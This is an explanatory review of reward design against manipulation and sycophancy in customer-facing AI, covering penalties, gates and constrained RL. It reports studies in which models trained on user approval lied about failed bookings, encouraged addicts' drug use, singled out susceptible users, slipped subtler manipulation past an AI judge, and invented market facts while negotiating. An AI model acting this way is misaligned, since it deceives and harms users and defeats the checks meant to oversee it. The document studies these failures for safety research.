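An effect test can miss exploitative pressure that relies on true statements. The customer who drops a fair claim because of the courier's lost pay may end up with the same beliefs as the customer who got the honest explanation, in which case both score −0.67. To catch this, a judge would have to assess the act itself, for instance whether the AI used guilt to make the customer give up something they were owed. A penalty based only on an act test or only on an effect test would therefore miss some manipulation.

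### Training a model to leave fewer false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training signal in the house-selling task. The table gives average results for some of the versions they tested. KTO is a training algorithm that learns from examples labelled good or bad, while PPO is one that repeatedly generates new conversations and adjusts the policy according to their scores.

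| Version | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct, as released | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

In the main result, misalignment fell from 0.49 to 0.11. Task reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, which the researchers do not regard as a significant sacrifice. But the best version was trained on the deception measure alone, so its reward was not a hybrid. The version trained on both criteria had a misalignment score of 0.29. Some of that difference probably comes from the algorithm, since KTO did no better when trained on misalignment alone.

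The table does not show that training for honesty lowered task reward, because KTO lost just as much when it was trained only to maximise task reward. Something about the training itself seems to have hurt performance. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of task reward. The task reward also measured the seller's success, so these runs provide little evidence about the effects of a deception penalty that competes with the listener's satisfaction.

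The scores in the table are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in this task usually ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the researchers rescaled that range linearly, a conversation that changed nothing would score about 0.67. The released model's 0.49 would then mean that buyers, on average, ended up slightly better informed than they began, and the trained model's 0.11 would mean that it corrected many more of their mistakes. Training would still have improved the model, but the released model would not have been misleading buyers on average to begin with.

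Some prompting results are also odd. Instructions to lie lowered the misalignment score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 0.68 to 0.47 in the same task, and instructions to be honest raised it to 0.75. The researchers suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie, and that the model told to be honest added so many caveats that it confused the buyer. Alternatively, the measure may be noisy when one language model has to guess what another believes.

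### What models learned from users' approval

About a year earlier, Williams and colleagues had studied what a policy learns when it is trained on users' approval, and whether standard safeguards prevent the resulting harm. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. Simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model with KTO, using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, to imitate feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They repeated this until the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

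They used four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** Users described a problem such as gambling, drug use or violent urges, and wanted encouragement to give in to it. The model learned to encourage them, sometimes with practical advice.
- **Booking.** The user wanted a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on the trip.
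- **Advice on a risky choice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever political view the user's question implied, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Training on users' approval also increased problematic behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some of what the model learned carried over to new situations. For example, the version trained to give advice on risky choices also lied consistently about failed bookings.

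The settings rewarded bad behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and the model's instructions included a note that users would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it. Users who took the harmful advice always enjoyed the result. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, so the experiments don't cover manipulation that builds up slowly.

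Most people seeking help with an addiction do not want a chatbot to encourage it, so the researchers mixed users who rewarded harmful validation with users who rewarded honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful validation, the model learned to identify and encourage them, while treating everyone else appropriately. In one comparison, which used a model trained with 10% such users, a man three days off methamphetamine asked whether to take some to get through his shifts. The model told him to take it when his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but urged him not to when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

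The profiles of susceptible users said or implied that they were gullible, but the model did not need this clue. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned that users who liked red would reward encouragement. In another version, all users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

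An average over all users can easily hide this behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference from the original model disappeared. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect flagged conversations from the training data, because general tests may never include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

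They also asked some of the trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and in the booking task one model wrote that mentioning the error was "not helpful". This looks like the sort of evidence a test of intent would need, but the researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A judge that relied on this reasoning might also have accepted its justifications for harmful advice.

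### Why safety data and filtering fell short

The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. The researchers used two public collections of preferred and rejected replies, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only a little. In therapy conversations, the safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests without making it any less harmful, so a developer relying on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the model was safer.

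The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to veto conversations before the policy learned from them. It had four versions. The first asked the judge only whether the replies were harmful. The second gave the judge a long list of principles, including honesty and avoiding manipulation. The third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the stricter threshold and the bad examples did not add up when the two were combined.

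In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users would have discovered a false claim when they tried to travel, but they might never notice this manipulation, because such remarks may be true and users seldom object to them.

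Williams and colleagues expected the filter to fail if the judge could not see the booking tool's errors. They therefore showed the judge the errors, told it that users could not see them, and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The judge still passed many of the evasive conversations. It also often missed subtle nudges in the setting with risky choices.

In therapy talk and politics, the judge recognised harmful replies well, and the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the model's average output. Yet the model learned to behave harmfully. The researchers found that training on borderline conversations, each of which the judge considered harmless, was enough to cause this, probably because the selection still favoured whatever pleased users most. Among the conversations that passed, the best-rated would tend to be those closest to being harmful, and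 repeated training on them could make the model's behaviour harmful. Better detection would help in the booking task but would not by itself prevent this effect.

### Evidence since 2024

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a later, similar case with real users, although the use of their ratings was only one of several changes in the update. Some newer models made few or no false claims in the 2026 refund tests, but this is limited reassurance about how they would behave after training, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct also had a good record before training.

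Belief misalignment might have helped somewhat with the evasive booking agent. A user who assumes that the booking system works is wrong at the start and still wrong after the agent changes the subject to the weather, so the evasion scores zero on that fact. Admitting the error scores below zero, which is better. A reward that included the measure would therefore favour admitting the error, but a filter that rejected only positive scores would not catch the evasion.

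Researchers at Google DeepMind have since applied both kinds of test to real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers test for the act by counting how often the model uses manipulative cues, and for the effect by measuring how far people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group that read information cards instead of talking to a model. As with deceptive regret, such a change does not by itself show that anyone was misled, because an honest and well-informed adviser could also change more minds than the cards.

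## Detecting and penalising capitulation

The belief misalignment score does not detect when an AI capitulates by giving a customer a full refund and credit, so a judge must check whether the customer was entitled to the money. An AI can also please people by conceding points of fact or moral judgement, and a judge needs different evidence to detect each kind of capitulation.

### Money, facts and moral judgement

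Suppose the customer with the late dinner wants a full refund, wants the AI to agree that the company's terms promise one for any delay, which is false, and wants to hear that they were right to scream at the courier. Granting any of these would probably calm them down. But the refund would cost the company money, agreeing about the terms would leave the customer with a false belief, and approving of the screaming would be unfair to the courier.

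A judge can check the refund against the company's rules and the order record, and the claim about the terms against the terms themselves. No document shows whether the customer was right to scream, so researchers use other people's verdicts. *SyPS* (2026), which tests how much a model's sycophancy depends on the wording of the prompt, scores moral judgement separately from agreement with a user's stated assumptions. For moral judgement, it uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and counts how often a model sides with posters whom the forum judged to be at fault.

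Some changes of answer under pressure are corrections rather than capitulation. If the customer points out that the order record shows a delay of 75 minutes and not 45, the AI should correct itself. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave way to users more often when their original answer was wrong than when it was right, although they also abandoned some correct answers. A judge that counted every change of answer as capitulation would probably penalise some useful corrections.

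A model can also refuse a claim warmly. *EIBench* includes scenes in which the user applies pressure and the model has to "remain firm but warm", as the AI does when it handles the late delivery honestly.

### What the counterpart has a claim to

A concession is warranted if the counterpart has a good claim to it, so a judge needs a standard for good claims. In the delivery example, the standard was the company's own terms, which the company can write to suit itself. Suppose the law where it operates grants a refund for very late food, but its terms rule out refunds for late orders. A penalty on every payment beyond the terms would train the AI to withhold money that customers could win in court. The company could describe the penalty as protection against giveaways, and the training data would show no obvious problem.

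The standard should therefore include at least the law and the company's public promises. Somebody still has to decide unclear cases, and a company that designs the reward will usually decide them itself. Models can also favour the company, as the false claims in the refund tests showed.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) sets out two standards from bargaining theory that are relevant to concessions and do not depend on one side's wishes. A deal is individually rational if each party does at least as well as it would with no deal. A division is envy-free if no party would prefer another's share.

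Individual rationality and envy-freeness are of limited use for detecting capitulation. If a seller would accept anything above $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100, every price in between is individually rational. A judge using this standard could detect that a seller gave in at $50, but could not distinguish $61 from $99. Envy-freeness suits two people dividing a set of items, but a customer with a complaint and a delivery company are not dividing anything. For complaints, a judge probably has to rely on rules, records and law.

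### Training a negotiator to concede less

Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that language models may concede too early in negotiations because their training has made them agreeable. If so, different training should help, and there is good evidence that it does. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at Microsoft to act for a principal in six simulated settings, such as haggling over a used item, dividing camping supplies and arranging a meeting. The model received one reward at the end of each conversation, based on how good the deal was for the principal.

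The untrained model often gave in at the first sign of resistance. In one example, it had a private target of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained model opened at $150, moved to $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190.

The trained models reduced concessions by becoming more selective about what they gave up, rather than by simply refusing more often. In the camping game, they held on to the supplies that mattered most to the principal and conceded the rest. The share of games in which they conceded too much fell from 17.3% to 13.6%. In job negotiations, the share of deals in which the worker got their preferred workplace rose from 39% to around 70%.

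After training on the meeting task, the model arranged fewer meetings (74% of games, down from 92%) but got the principal's favourite available slot more often (38% of games, up from 16%). The baseline was a model already trained on a different negotiation task, not an untrained one.

When the researchers trained the model only to copy example negotiations in the camping game, excessive concessions rose to 29.4%. The model seems to have learned from the outcome reward when to hold firm.

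However, this selectivity served only the principal. When the model haggled as a buyer, its reward for a price p was:

r = (p(max) − p) / (p(max) − p(min))

p(max) is the listing price and p(min) is the buyer's target, and the researchers limited the reward to between 0 and 1. Accepting $250 in the example would have earned the buyer (275 − 250) / 66, or about 0.38, while $190 earned the full 1. The seller's reward mirrors the buyer's, and within this range the two add up to 1. Every dollar the buyer concedes therefore lowers the buyer's reward, no matter how good the seller's claim to it is.

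In the games about dividing items, Hua and colleagues defined a fair share as the best a player could get in a division that was envy-free and wasted nothing. They used it to account for difficulty, making the reward rise most steeply around that share. The reward keeps rising above the fair share, so this standard doesn't limit what the model may take. If the fair share is worth 60% of the maximum, a deal at exactly that level earns a reward of about 0.54, and taking everything earns 1.

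The training also affected the model's honesty. After the imitation stage of the haggling task, nearly 30% of its messages referred to market prices or comparable items, up from under 4%. The game contained no such information, so the model made up some of these references. The researchers treat this as a limitation. Rewarding firmness without constraining manipulation can evidently lead a model to support its position with invented facts.

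### How a minority of users lowered the bar for everyone

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang and colleagues) provides the best evidence on capitulation in moral judgement. It uses RLVER's method, in which the reward is the simulated user's final mood. In RLVER's pool of 500 user profiles, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The policy is not told which users these are. It could learn to recognise them and validate only them, or it could start validating everyone.

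The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pools that differed only in the share of validation-seekers (0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%). They gave each model 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum, half by people the community had judged to be at fault and half by people it had not. Judge models marked a reply as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. A warm reply that also named the fault did not count. Two people labelled 150 of the replies, and where they agreed, the judge models matched them about 97% of the time.

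Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training with no validation-seekers left the rate almost unchanged, at 34% to 36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by about 3 points according to one judge and 4 according to another. Empathy training itself therefore did not cause the increase. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) trained the same base model with a different empathy reward, and the model became more empathetic but not less sycophantic.

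Asking for honesty hardly helped. Some versions of the posts ended with a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". In the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with such a request and by 13 without one. This difference is too small to show that the request gave any protection. The request had barely affected the original model either.

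The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the mood score with a model's rating of the whole conversation. The model could not see the user's profile or the mood score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. At-fault posters who asked for honesty still got more endorsement when half the training users were validation-seekers. The validation-seekers' hidden preference probably influenced the reward through their reactions, which the rating model could read.

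The policy had little chance to learn which users to validate. A user's opening message was a poor indicator of their goal, and the policy rarely tried a challenging reply in training, so it seldom got evidence from the reward that some users would have preferred candour.

When told each user's goal, the policy endorsed at least 96% of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did. This resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues found when user profiles revealed who was susceptible. It is not a solution, because the user's wishes now decided the verdict, and at-fault posters who asked for honesty still got about 3 points more endorsement than before training.

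Publicly released models show a similar but less consistent pattern. Before testing, Zhang and colleagues predicted in writing that two of them would be more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. An RLVER model was, but MINT-4B showed no increase according to one judge and barely any according to the other, so the prediction failed. Five of the six usable models showed the effect under both judges, and in Kardia-R1 endorsement rose from 30% to 64%. These models differ from their base models in data, reward and training method, so their user mix may not be the reason.

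The controlled experiments are more convincing about the cause, but they mostly cover one small model and one family of simulated users. They also use a forum's vote as the ground truth for who was at fault, although the voters had read only one side of each story.

### Tests that missed it

A developer using standard tests would probably not have noticed. On SycophancyEval, which tests mainly whether a model gives up factual answers, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, scores were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers. The ELEPHANT benchmark's measure of validating replies did not rise either. That measure mostly detects warmth, and it counted 73% to 92% of the Qwen models' warm replies as validating even when those replies told the poster what they had done wrong.

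*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of RLVER, has a similar gap. It ran 480 conversations with simulated users who gaslit the model, escalated or pressed for unconditional validation. The strongest RLVER model scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It was better at improving the user's emotional state but not measurably better at tracking it. The researchers caution that the results hold only within this family of simulators.

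The audit shows that the model copes well with difficult users, but not how it does so, because it did not test whether the model endorsed people who were in the wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested a released RLVER model trained with the same algorithm, also with written reasoning, and found that it endorsed at-fault posters more than its base model did. A model can evidently score well under pressure and still endorse people too readily.

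### Discrimination and criterion

Zhang and colleagues' result could mean that the model had become worse at telling who was at fault. It could also mean that the model could tell just as well but had become readier to endorse. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these possibilities. Imagine that each post gives the model some amount of evidence that the poster is blameless, and that the model endorses whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Two rates are needed:

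- H, the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses
- F, the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower rates negative. Discrimination, d′, and the criterion, c, are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means the model treats the two groups more differently, and a higher c means it is more reluctant to endorse anyone. The original Qwen model had H = 0.61 and F = 0.34, which convert to 0.28 and −0.41. Its d′ was therefore 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69, and its c was −(0.28 − 0.41) / 2, or about 0.07. The model was close to neutral about endorsing but not very good at telling the groups apart.

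Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 according to one judge and by 0.69 according to the other. Discrimination did not fall, and if anything rose slightly. The model was therefore no worse at recognising fault, but it had become more willing to tell people that they had done nothing wrong, whether or not this was true.

A test that contains only at-fault posters, like the moral part of *SyPS*, measures F but not H, so it can show that endorsement has risen but not whether the cause is a lower threshold or worse judgement.

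### Why a flat penalty on agreement falls short

Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model endorses the user would make the policy endorse less often, but it would give the policy no information about who is right, because the penalty is the same whether or not the user is at fault. The table shows the effect of moving the criterion while discrimination stays at 0.69. The last column assumes that half the users were at fault, and counts a reply as correct if it endorses a user who was not at fault or withholds endorsement from one who was.

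| Criterion | Not at fault, endorsed | At fault, endorsed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.39 (after a fall of 0.46) | 77% | 52% | 63% |
| 0.07 (original model) | 61% | 34% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 44% | 20% | 62% |
| 1.30 | 17% | 5% | 56% |

A moderate penalty could undo the damage from training, and Zhang and colleagues recommend controlling the criterion because discrimination is intact. But a penalty can only move the model up and down this table. To endorse only 5% of at-fault posters, the model would have to withhold support from 83% of those who had done nothing wrong. With refunds, it would be withholding support from customers with valid claims. A cap on vouchers, such as Meituan's, carries the same risk if it ignores who is owed one.

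A flat penalty could also change discrimination. If blameless users rewarded endorsement more than others, their endorsements would persist despite the penalty more often. Related experiments suggest that the criterion usually moves more. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes meant to make models readier to give one answer moved the criterion in all 14 usable comparisons but reliably moved discrimination (d′) in only 3. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether using a tool is warranted. Adjusting a model's internal activations shifted its criterion for acting without significantly changing its discrimination, while training on correct answers improved discrimination and also moved the criterion. Neither study concerned moral judgement, but both support the idea that improving discrimination requires information about which answers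 are right.

Removing a reward model's preference for agreement can also increase capitulation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took several reward models, which score replies for training, and deleted the internal signal that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing with it. The rate at which one model gave up a correct answer fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions, but another model's rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on multiple-choice maths.

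### Penalising a similar tone

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a penalty based on emotional similarity. They worry that an AI that mirrors a young person's distress keeps them from learning to manage it. Their reward for a reply y to a message x is:

R = R(helpful) − 0.1 × max(0, sim(x, y) − 0.3)

The term sim(x, y) is the similarity between the emotional tone of the message and that of the reply, measured by a model trained on tweets. There is no penalty when the similarity is below 0.3. The penalty is 0.05 points at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.07 points for a perfect match. The weight and threshold are theoretical starting values, and the paper reports no training run.

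As a penalty on capitulation, this formula has a more basic flaw than a flat penalty on agreement, because it does not measure agreement. Suppose a furious customer says they were right to scream at the courier. The cheerful reply "You did nothing wrong!" might escape the penalty because its tone differs from the complaint's. A sombre reply that says the evening sounds miserable, but that the courier did not deserve the abuse, might incur it. The formula also has no term for fault, so it does not train the policy to distinguish justified complaints from unjustified ones made in the same tone.

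Jiao and colleagues designed the penalty to reduce mirroring, and it may do that. They combine it with a separate principle that a judge should mark down replies that present distorted thinking as fact. That principle is closer to a test for capitulation, because the judge has to consider whether the user is right.

### Penalising agreement only when the user is wrong

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, propose a penalty that depends on who is right. They used public reward models to score sets of 64 replies that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they selected the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

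Their corrected reward is r − λA, where A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it does not, and it applies only when the user's position is false. When the user is right, agreement costs nothing. They also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

Here β is the training strength. In the idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward. The average factor is m₁ for agreeing replies and m₀ for correcting replies. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero.

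Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 34% of the time, and training favours agreeing replies by a factor of three. Without a penalty, agreement would rise to (0.34 × 3) / (0.34 × 3 + 0.66), or about 61%. The penalty cancels the factor of three and returns agreement to 34%. This version therefore preserves whatever sycophancy the model had before training, and reducing it would require a larger penalty.

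Penalising capitulation during training is difficult in practice because it requires knowing which users are wrong and detecting agreement even when the model expresses it through selective framing. Questions with known answers can identify users who are wrong about facts, and the order record and the rules can often identify those who are wrong about refunds. Moral judgement would require something like the forum's verdicts for every training conversation. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal when selecting among replies reduced sycophancy.

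Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties, with mixed results. Penalising endorsement of users who wanted reflection or debate lowered endorsement in some runs but raised it in another. Another penalty depended on fault, and its first version made training collapse. The second version removed endorsement in one run, partly removed it in another and failed in a third, but it preserved more support for people who deserved it than an unconditional penalty did, as the signal detection argument would predict. The researchers do not offer any of these penalties as a fix. They suggest that developers audit and report the mix of simulated users, and perhaps add users who reward being challenged.

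## Four ways to combine the outcome score with the constraints

When a judge flags manipulation or capitulation, the designer has to decide how the flags should affect the reward. The designer can subtract a penalty for each violation, withhold the reward from any conversation that contains one, cap how often violations occur, or scale each criterion separately before adding them up.

The late delivery shows how these rules differ. The scores below are made up for illustration and do not come from an experiment.

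| Handling | Outcome score | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation and apology | 0.70 | none |
| False promise of a call | 0.90 | manipulation |
| Full refund and credit | 0.95 | capitulation |
| Cold recital of the clause | 0.30 | none |

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest hybrid reward is a weighted sum:

R = O − w₁M − w₂K

O is the outcome score. M is 1 if the judge finds manipulation and 0 otherwise, and K is defined the same way for capitulation. The penalty weights w₁ and w₂ set how much outcome score is needed to offset one violation.

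If the judge never makes a mistake, the honest explanation scores 0.70, the false promise 0.90 − w₁ and the giveaway 0.95 − w₂. The honest explanation therefore scores highest only if the weight on manipulation (w₁) exceeds 0.20 and the weight on capitulation (w₂) exceeds 0.25.

To choose these weights, the designer must know how much a violation can raise the outcome score. A weight of 0.25 would deter this false promise, but not a lie that raised a customer's mood from 0.30 to 0.90. If the judge were perfect, the designer could solve this with very large weights, because the honest explanation would never incur a penalty.

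Changing a weight may also have less effect than you would expect from the formula. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models at NVIDIA to solve maths problems correctly and keep answers under a length limit. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. The models tended to master the easier criterion first, whatever its weight. In a complaint, the easier criterion may well be avoiding violations, because a model can do that by reciting the refund clause.

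### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose now that the judge catches the false promise only half the time. It also wrongly flags the honest explanation as manipulation 20% of the time, perhaps mistaking a sincere apology for emotional pressure. It never flags the cold recital, which contains little to flag. Leaving the giveaway aside, the average rewards at a penalty weight w are:

- honest explanation: 0.70 − 0.20w
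- false promise: 0.90 − 0.50w
- cold recital: 0.30

The honest explanation scores higher than the false promise if w is above about 0.67, and higher than the cold recital if w is below 2. A very heavy penalty is therefore no longer safe, because it trains the model to be cold.

If the judge catches the false promise only 25% of the time, honesty beats the false promise only at weights above 4 and beats the cold recital only at weights below 2, so no weight lets it beat both. The false promise wins at weights below 2.4, and the cold recital wins above that. With these outcome scores and this rate of false alarms, the judge has to catch more than 30% of the false promises for any weight to work.

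This requirement is stricter than the one for training that uses the judge's verdict alone. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training in which the whole reward is a pass or fail from an unreliable checker. They found that the result depends on the share of good answers that the checker passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. If this difference is positive, errors slow learning but good answers still come to dominate eventually, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. Experiments with a small model that wrote Python code showed the same switch at zero.

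The weaker judge in the delivery example passes 80% of honest explanations and 75% of false promises, so its verdicts alone would slowly favour the honest explanation over the lie. But the customer's mood gives the lie an advantage of 0.20, which a judge only slightly better than chance cannot offset.

Correcting for the judge's known error rates would not help here either. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests such corrections on maths problems, with a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. One correction, which subtracts a constant from each verdict and divides the result by another constant, brought results close to those from training with an error-free checker. In the delivery example, the equivalent correction would multiply the penalty weight by 1/(0.25 − 0.20), or 20, but no penalty weight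 works in that example. The judge wrongly flags some honest explanations but never the recital, so applying the same correction to all honest replies leaves the recital with its advantage.

### Withholding the whole reward

A gate removes the need to choose a weight:

R = O if the judge finds no violation, and 0 if it finds one

With a perfect judge, the false promise and the giveaway both score 0, and the honest explanation scores highest at 0.70. This holds no matter how happy a lie would make the customer.

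Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, use a gate to stop small language models from giving harmful replies. They leave the models themselves unchanged. Instead, a separate agent learns which of eleven methods to use for rewriting a model's instructions after a poor reply. An evaluating model scores each new reply for quality, q, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The agent's reward is:

r = q⁶ × s⁴, or 0 if any critical safety measure falls below a threshold, for example 0.8

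Even without the gate, the product is strict, since a reply with a quality of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6 would earn only about 0.07. The gate rules out any remaining trade-off between quality and safety. Averaged over four models, the combined score rose from 0.31 without the system to 0.82 with it, although one fixed rewriting method reached 0.81. These results are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the gate. The same evaluator also supplied both the rewards and the final scores. The quality score rates the reply, not how the user felt afterwards, and Orme and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

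Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a gate can make a model put one goal ahead of another. When they rewarded a short answer only if it was correct, accuracy on a set of hard competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The model had stopped giving up correctness for brevity, which moderate changes to the reward weights had not reliably achieved. But a gate on manipulation depends on a fallible judge, because a program can't check for manipulation the way it can check a maths answer.

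With the judge that catches half the lies, the honest explanation passes the gate 80% of the time and earns 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 on average, while the false promise earns only 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. With the judge that catches a quarter of them, the false promise earns 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, more than the honest explanation's 0.56. Training would then teach the model to lie, even though the rule gives no reward to any lie the judge catches. For the honest explanation to earn more under the gate, the judge has to catch about 38% of the false promises, compared with 30% under a well-chosen penalty weight.

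A gate also treats a minor violation like a grave one, and it scores both zero, the same as an honest conversation that leaves the customer furious. The designer can break this tie by scoring violations −1. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple compared both versions in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026). They trained models to finish tasks within a limited number of steps, words or calls to other software. With the plain gate, the share of tasks completed within budget was on average 3.3 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. With the −1 gate, it was 6.0 points below, although models trained this way generally stayed within budget most often. The researchers suggest that the heavier penalty made models hesitant near the limit.

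The delivery example shows how the same hesitancy could arise in conversation. With the better of the two judges, the −1 gate lowers the honest explanation's average to 0.36, just above the cold recital's 0.30. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, a program counted the spending exactly, so an honest model never lost its reward by mistake. Most of their comparisons also use only one training run per method.

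### Capping the average with a penalty that adjusts itself

For some behaviours, a company can more easily choose an acceptable rate than a price. Researchers call the resulting problem a constrained Markov decision process. The policy has to achieve the highest possible average outcome, J(O), while keeping the average rate of some behaviour, J(V), at or below a cap, d. The usual method folds the cap into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

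L = J(O) − λ(J(V) − d)

Training changes the policy to raise L. After each round, it also adjusts the penalty weight λ:

new λ = λ + η(J(V) − d), or 0 if this is negative

The step size η controls how fast the weight changes. Suppose a company wants vouchers in at most 30% of conversations, and the current weight is 0.10 with a step size of 0.5. If the model issues vouchers in 50% of conversations, the weight rises by 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.10, to 0.20. If the share then falls to 20%, the weight drops to 0.15. Meituan's voucher cap uses the same principle but replaces this simple update with a more elaborate PID controller.

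Within any one round, this is still a weighted sum, so an unreliable judge causes the same problem. The cap also limits how often the judge flags manipulation, not how often the model manipulates. With the weaker judge from the delivery example and a 2% cap on flagged manipulation, the policy with the highest average outcome would make false promises in 8% of conversations, of which the judge would catch a quarter, and coldly recite the refund clause in the other 92%. It would never give the honest explanation, because the judge would sometimes flag it by mistake, and it would improve mood less per flag than false promises do.

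The method has weaknesses even when the count is exact. The policy and the penalty weight keep reacting to each other, and the mathematical guarantees generally cover the average over training rather than the final model a company deploys. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that developers cannot average the parameters of a large model, and proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the average exceeds the cap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes testing whether the finished model meets the cap with high probability. Lamb and colleagues put an upper limit on the weight, and accept that their models may then miss the target rate. On its own, their adjustable penalty averaged 7.5 points below the best method. With an extra penalty for how far a model exceeded its allowance, the gap was 2.9 points, the smallest of the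 methods they compared.

### Capping the outcome score

A designer can also limit how much of the outcome score counts. There is a precedent in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, where Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained the early language model GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. Two automatic scores measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply and whether its intent matched. As training raised either score, the replies first got better and then got worse. The researchers call the turning point a proxy point, because beyond it the score is no longer a good proxy for quality.

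They then trained models to bring each average score to its proxy point and hold it there, using adjustable weights. The best version produced better replies than a fixed weighted sum, even though they had tuned the fixed weights over the same number of preliminary runs. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The two scores influenced each other, so the best targets for using them together differed from the best targets for each score alone.

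"Quality" in this experiment was an average of other automatic measures, and the method requires at least occasional access to the measure the designer really cares about. For complaints, people might have to read a sample of conversations to find the level above which satisfaction comes mostly from lies and giveaways.

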